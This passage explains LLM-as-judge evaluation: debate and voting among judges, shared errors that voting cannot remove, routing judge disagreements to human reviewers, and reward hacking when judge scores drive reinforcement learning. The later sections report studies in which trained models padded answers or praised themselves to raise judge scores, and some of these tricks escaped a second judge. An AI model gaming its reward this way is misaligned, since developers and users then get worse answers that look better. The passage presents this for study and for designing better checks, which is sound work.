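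Song and colleagues tested debates between different models, and none of the four pairings beat the best single judge. Pairing different models might have helped because two copies of one model with the same prompt can add little to each other's judgments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and debates between stronger models may be more useful.

Debate can also make judges more sensitive to things they should ignore. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critic challenged a judge's choice between two answers. Before the debate, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on 79% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places. After one round with a second copy of itself as critic, it kept 67%. Lengthening one answer also changed more verdicts after the debate than before it. Some of this may be noise, since a debate that ends differently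 each time would also make verdicts less consistent. Further rounds did not reverse these effects. A "meta-judge" that read several independent judgments and then wrote its own was less biased than the debate.

### Where judges agree, and where they don't

Several judges can also vote without discussion. SLR-Eval takes nine verdicts on every requirement, three from each of three models. The majority verdict agreed with one human reviewer 92.4% of the time and with the other 89.7%, compared with 91.3% and 88.5% for a single verdict. The gain of about one percentage point is small for nine times as many calls.

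Voting removes only the errors that judges make independently. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20 of 100 messages in a group chat. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 10 messages. If all three misjudge the same 20 because they prefer long messages, the majority will be wrong on all 20. A debate wouldn't help either, because the judges would already agree. FACTS Grounding averages scores from judges built by different developers, which reduces self-preference but not a preference that the judges share.

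Disagreement among judges can still show which items people should check. If the three judges' errors were independent, they would all agree on about 52 of the 100 messages and be wrong on only one of them. The developer could accept those verdicts and have people check the other 48. If the judges shared all their errors, they would agree on all 100 messages, so people would check none and the developer would accept 20 wrong verdicts.

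Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) tested such a filter on a subjective criterion, user satisfaction, in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They simulated conversations in which users with different personalities booked hotels or restaurants. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5-mini, decided which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying. Two people answered the same question for each of 175 pairs.

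| Ratings compared | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Without ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| Without ties, where both judges agree | 83.2% | Not reported |

The judges agreed with each other on 74% of the pairs, and on those they matched people's clear preferences 83.2% of the time. The rise from 76.3% doesn't mean either judge improved. When two judges pick opposite winners, exactly one of them matches any person who picked a winner, so their average on those pairs is always 50%. Leaving those pairs out always raises the overall figure as long as the judges do better than chance on the rest. The remaining pairs may also be easier, in which case two people would agree on them more often too.

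The 83.2% figure also excludes ties, which made up 22% of people's ratings. Gemma called a tie on only 0.6% of pairs, so two agreeing judges nearly always name a winner. If people called ties at the same 22% rate on the pairs where the judges agreed, the judges would match about $0.78 \times 0.832 \approx 65\%$ of all human ratings there. A developer using this filter would still pick a winner on many pairs where people see no difference.

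The filter can miss errors that both judges make, as another result from the same study suggests. The judges had to name the three most visible of ten personality traits in each simulated user. For users who were supposed to be closed to new ideas, that trait scored an average of 0.08 out of 5, so both judges almost never detected it. These users wrote only about seven words per turn. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues suggest that traits which show mainly in what people leave out are hard to detect in short conversations. The simulated users may also have portrayed the trait badly. Either way, when both judges miss a trait in a quiet user, they agree, and the filter never sends the case to a person.

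To catch errors the judges share, a developer needs people to review a random sample of the items the judges agree on, as well as the items they disagree on. The disputed items may need several human raters each, because people often disagree about them too.

### When the judge's score becomes a reward

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. A small error by the judge that matters little in an evaluation can become a serious problem in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

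Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions against lists of requirements. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini (weak) in some runs and GPT-OSS 120B (strong) in others. To see which gains were real, a separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers during training. The researchers counted how many of the requirements that the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members.

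With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–28% and the score kept rising. Both judges made the same kinds of error. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, only implied what it asked for, or only addressed the right general topic.

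Training with a stronger judge left some problems unsolved. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In these datasets, every rubric requirement awarded points for something the answer contained and none deducted points, so the model could raise its score by adding material and faced no penalty for adding too much.

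Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking to study how it develops. They gave Qwen3 4B a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or a particular word. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, but the one rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1. This did not happen in the other two settings, possibly because the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

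A second judge can miss such tricks. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the model trained on instructions with the bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to favor some of the same habits.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores diverge from the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. This method can miss a bias that both judges share. If both prefer long answers, for example, their scores can rise together as the answers grow longer and may never diverge. A constant bias, such as scoring every answer half a point too high, does no harm because it shifts every score equally.

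Comparing judges with people is the stronger check. The panel members that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with human graders at a macro-F1 of 79–81 out of 100, which is in the range reported for agreement between people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested judges on choosing between the outputs of a trained model and the original model, with three experts judging each of 100 samples. A majority vote of three model judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.30. Agreement was 78–84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements but only 50–66% on whether it was clear how to carry the plan out, where some judges did little better than guessing between two options.

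None of these experiments trained a model to show restraint. *When2Speak* did use reinforcement learning to change how readily a model spoke, but it measured the result against fixed labels, without people or a second judge. The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use for the reward shows what could go wrong. If requirement $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $g_i$ is 1 when the judge finds that it applies and 0 otherwise, the reward is

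$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

Suppose a rubric for the launch discussion gives one point for mentioning the dates of the fair and one for mentioning the tests. An assistant that cuts in on Ana's question to Ben and mentions both scores 1, and one that stays silent scores 0, so training would teach the assistant to interrupt. The developer could add a requirement with a weight of −3 for cutting in on a question meant for someone else. Silence would then score $3/5 = 0.6$ and the interruption $2/5 = 0.4$. But if the judge failed to recognise the interruption, it would score $5/5 = 1$, so training would favour the kinds of interruption that the judge misses.
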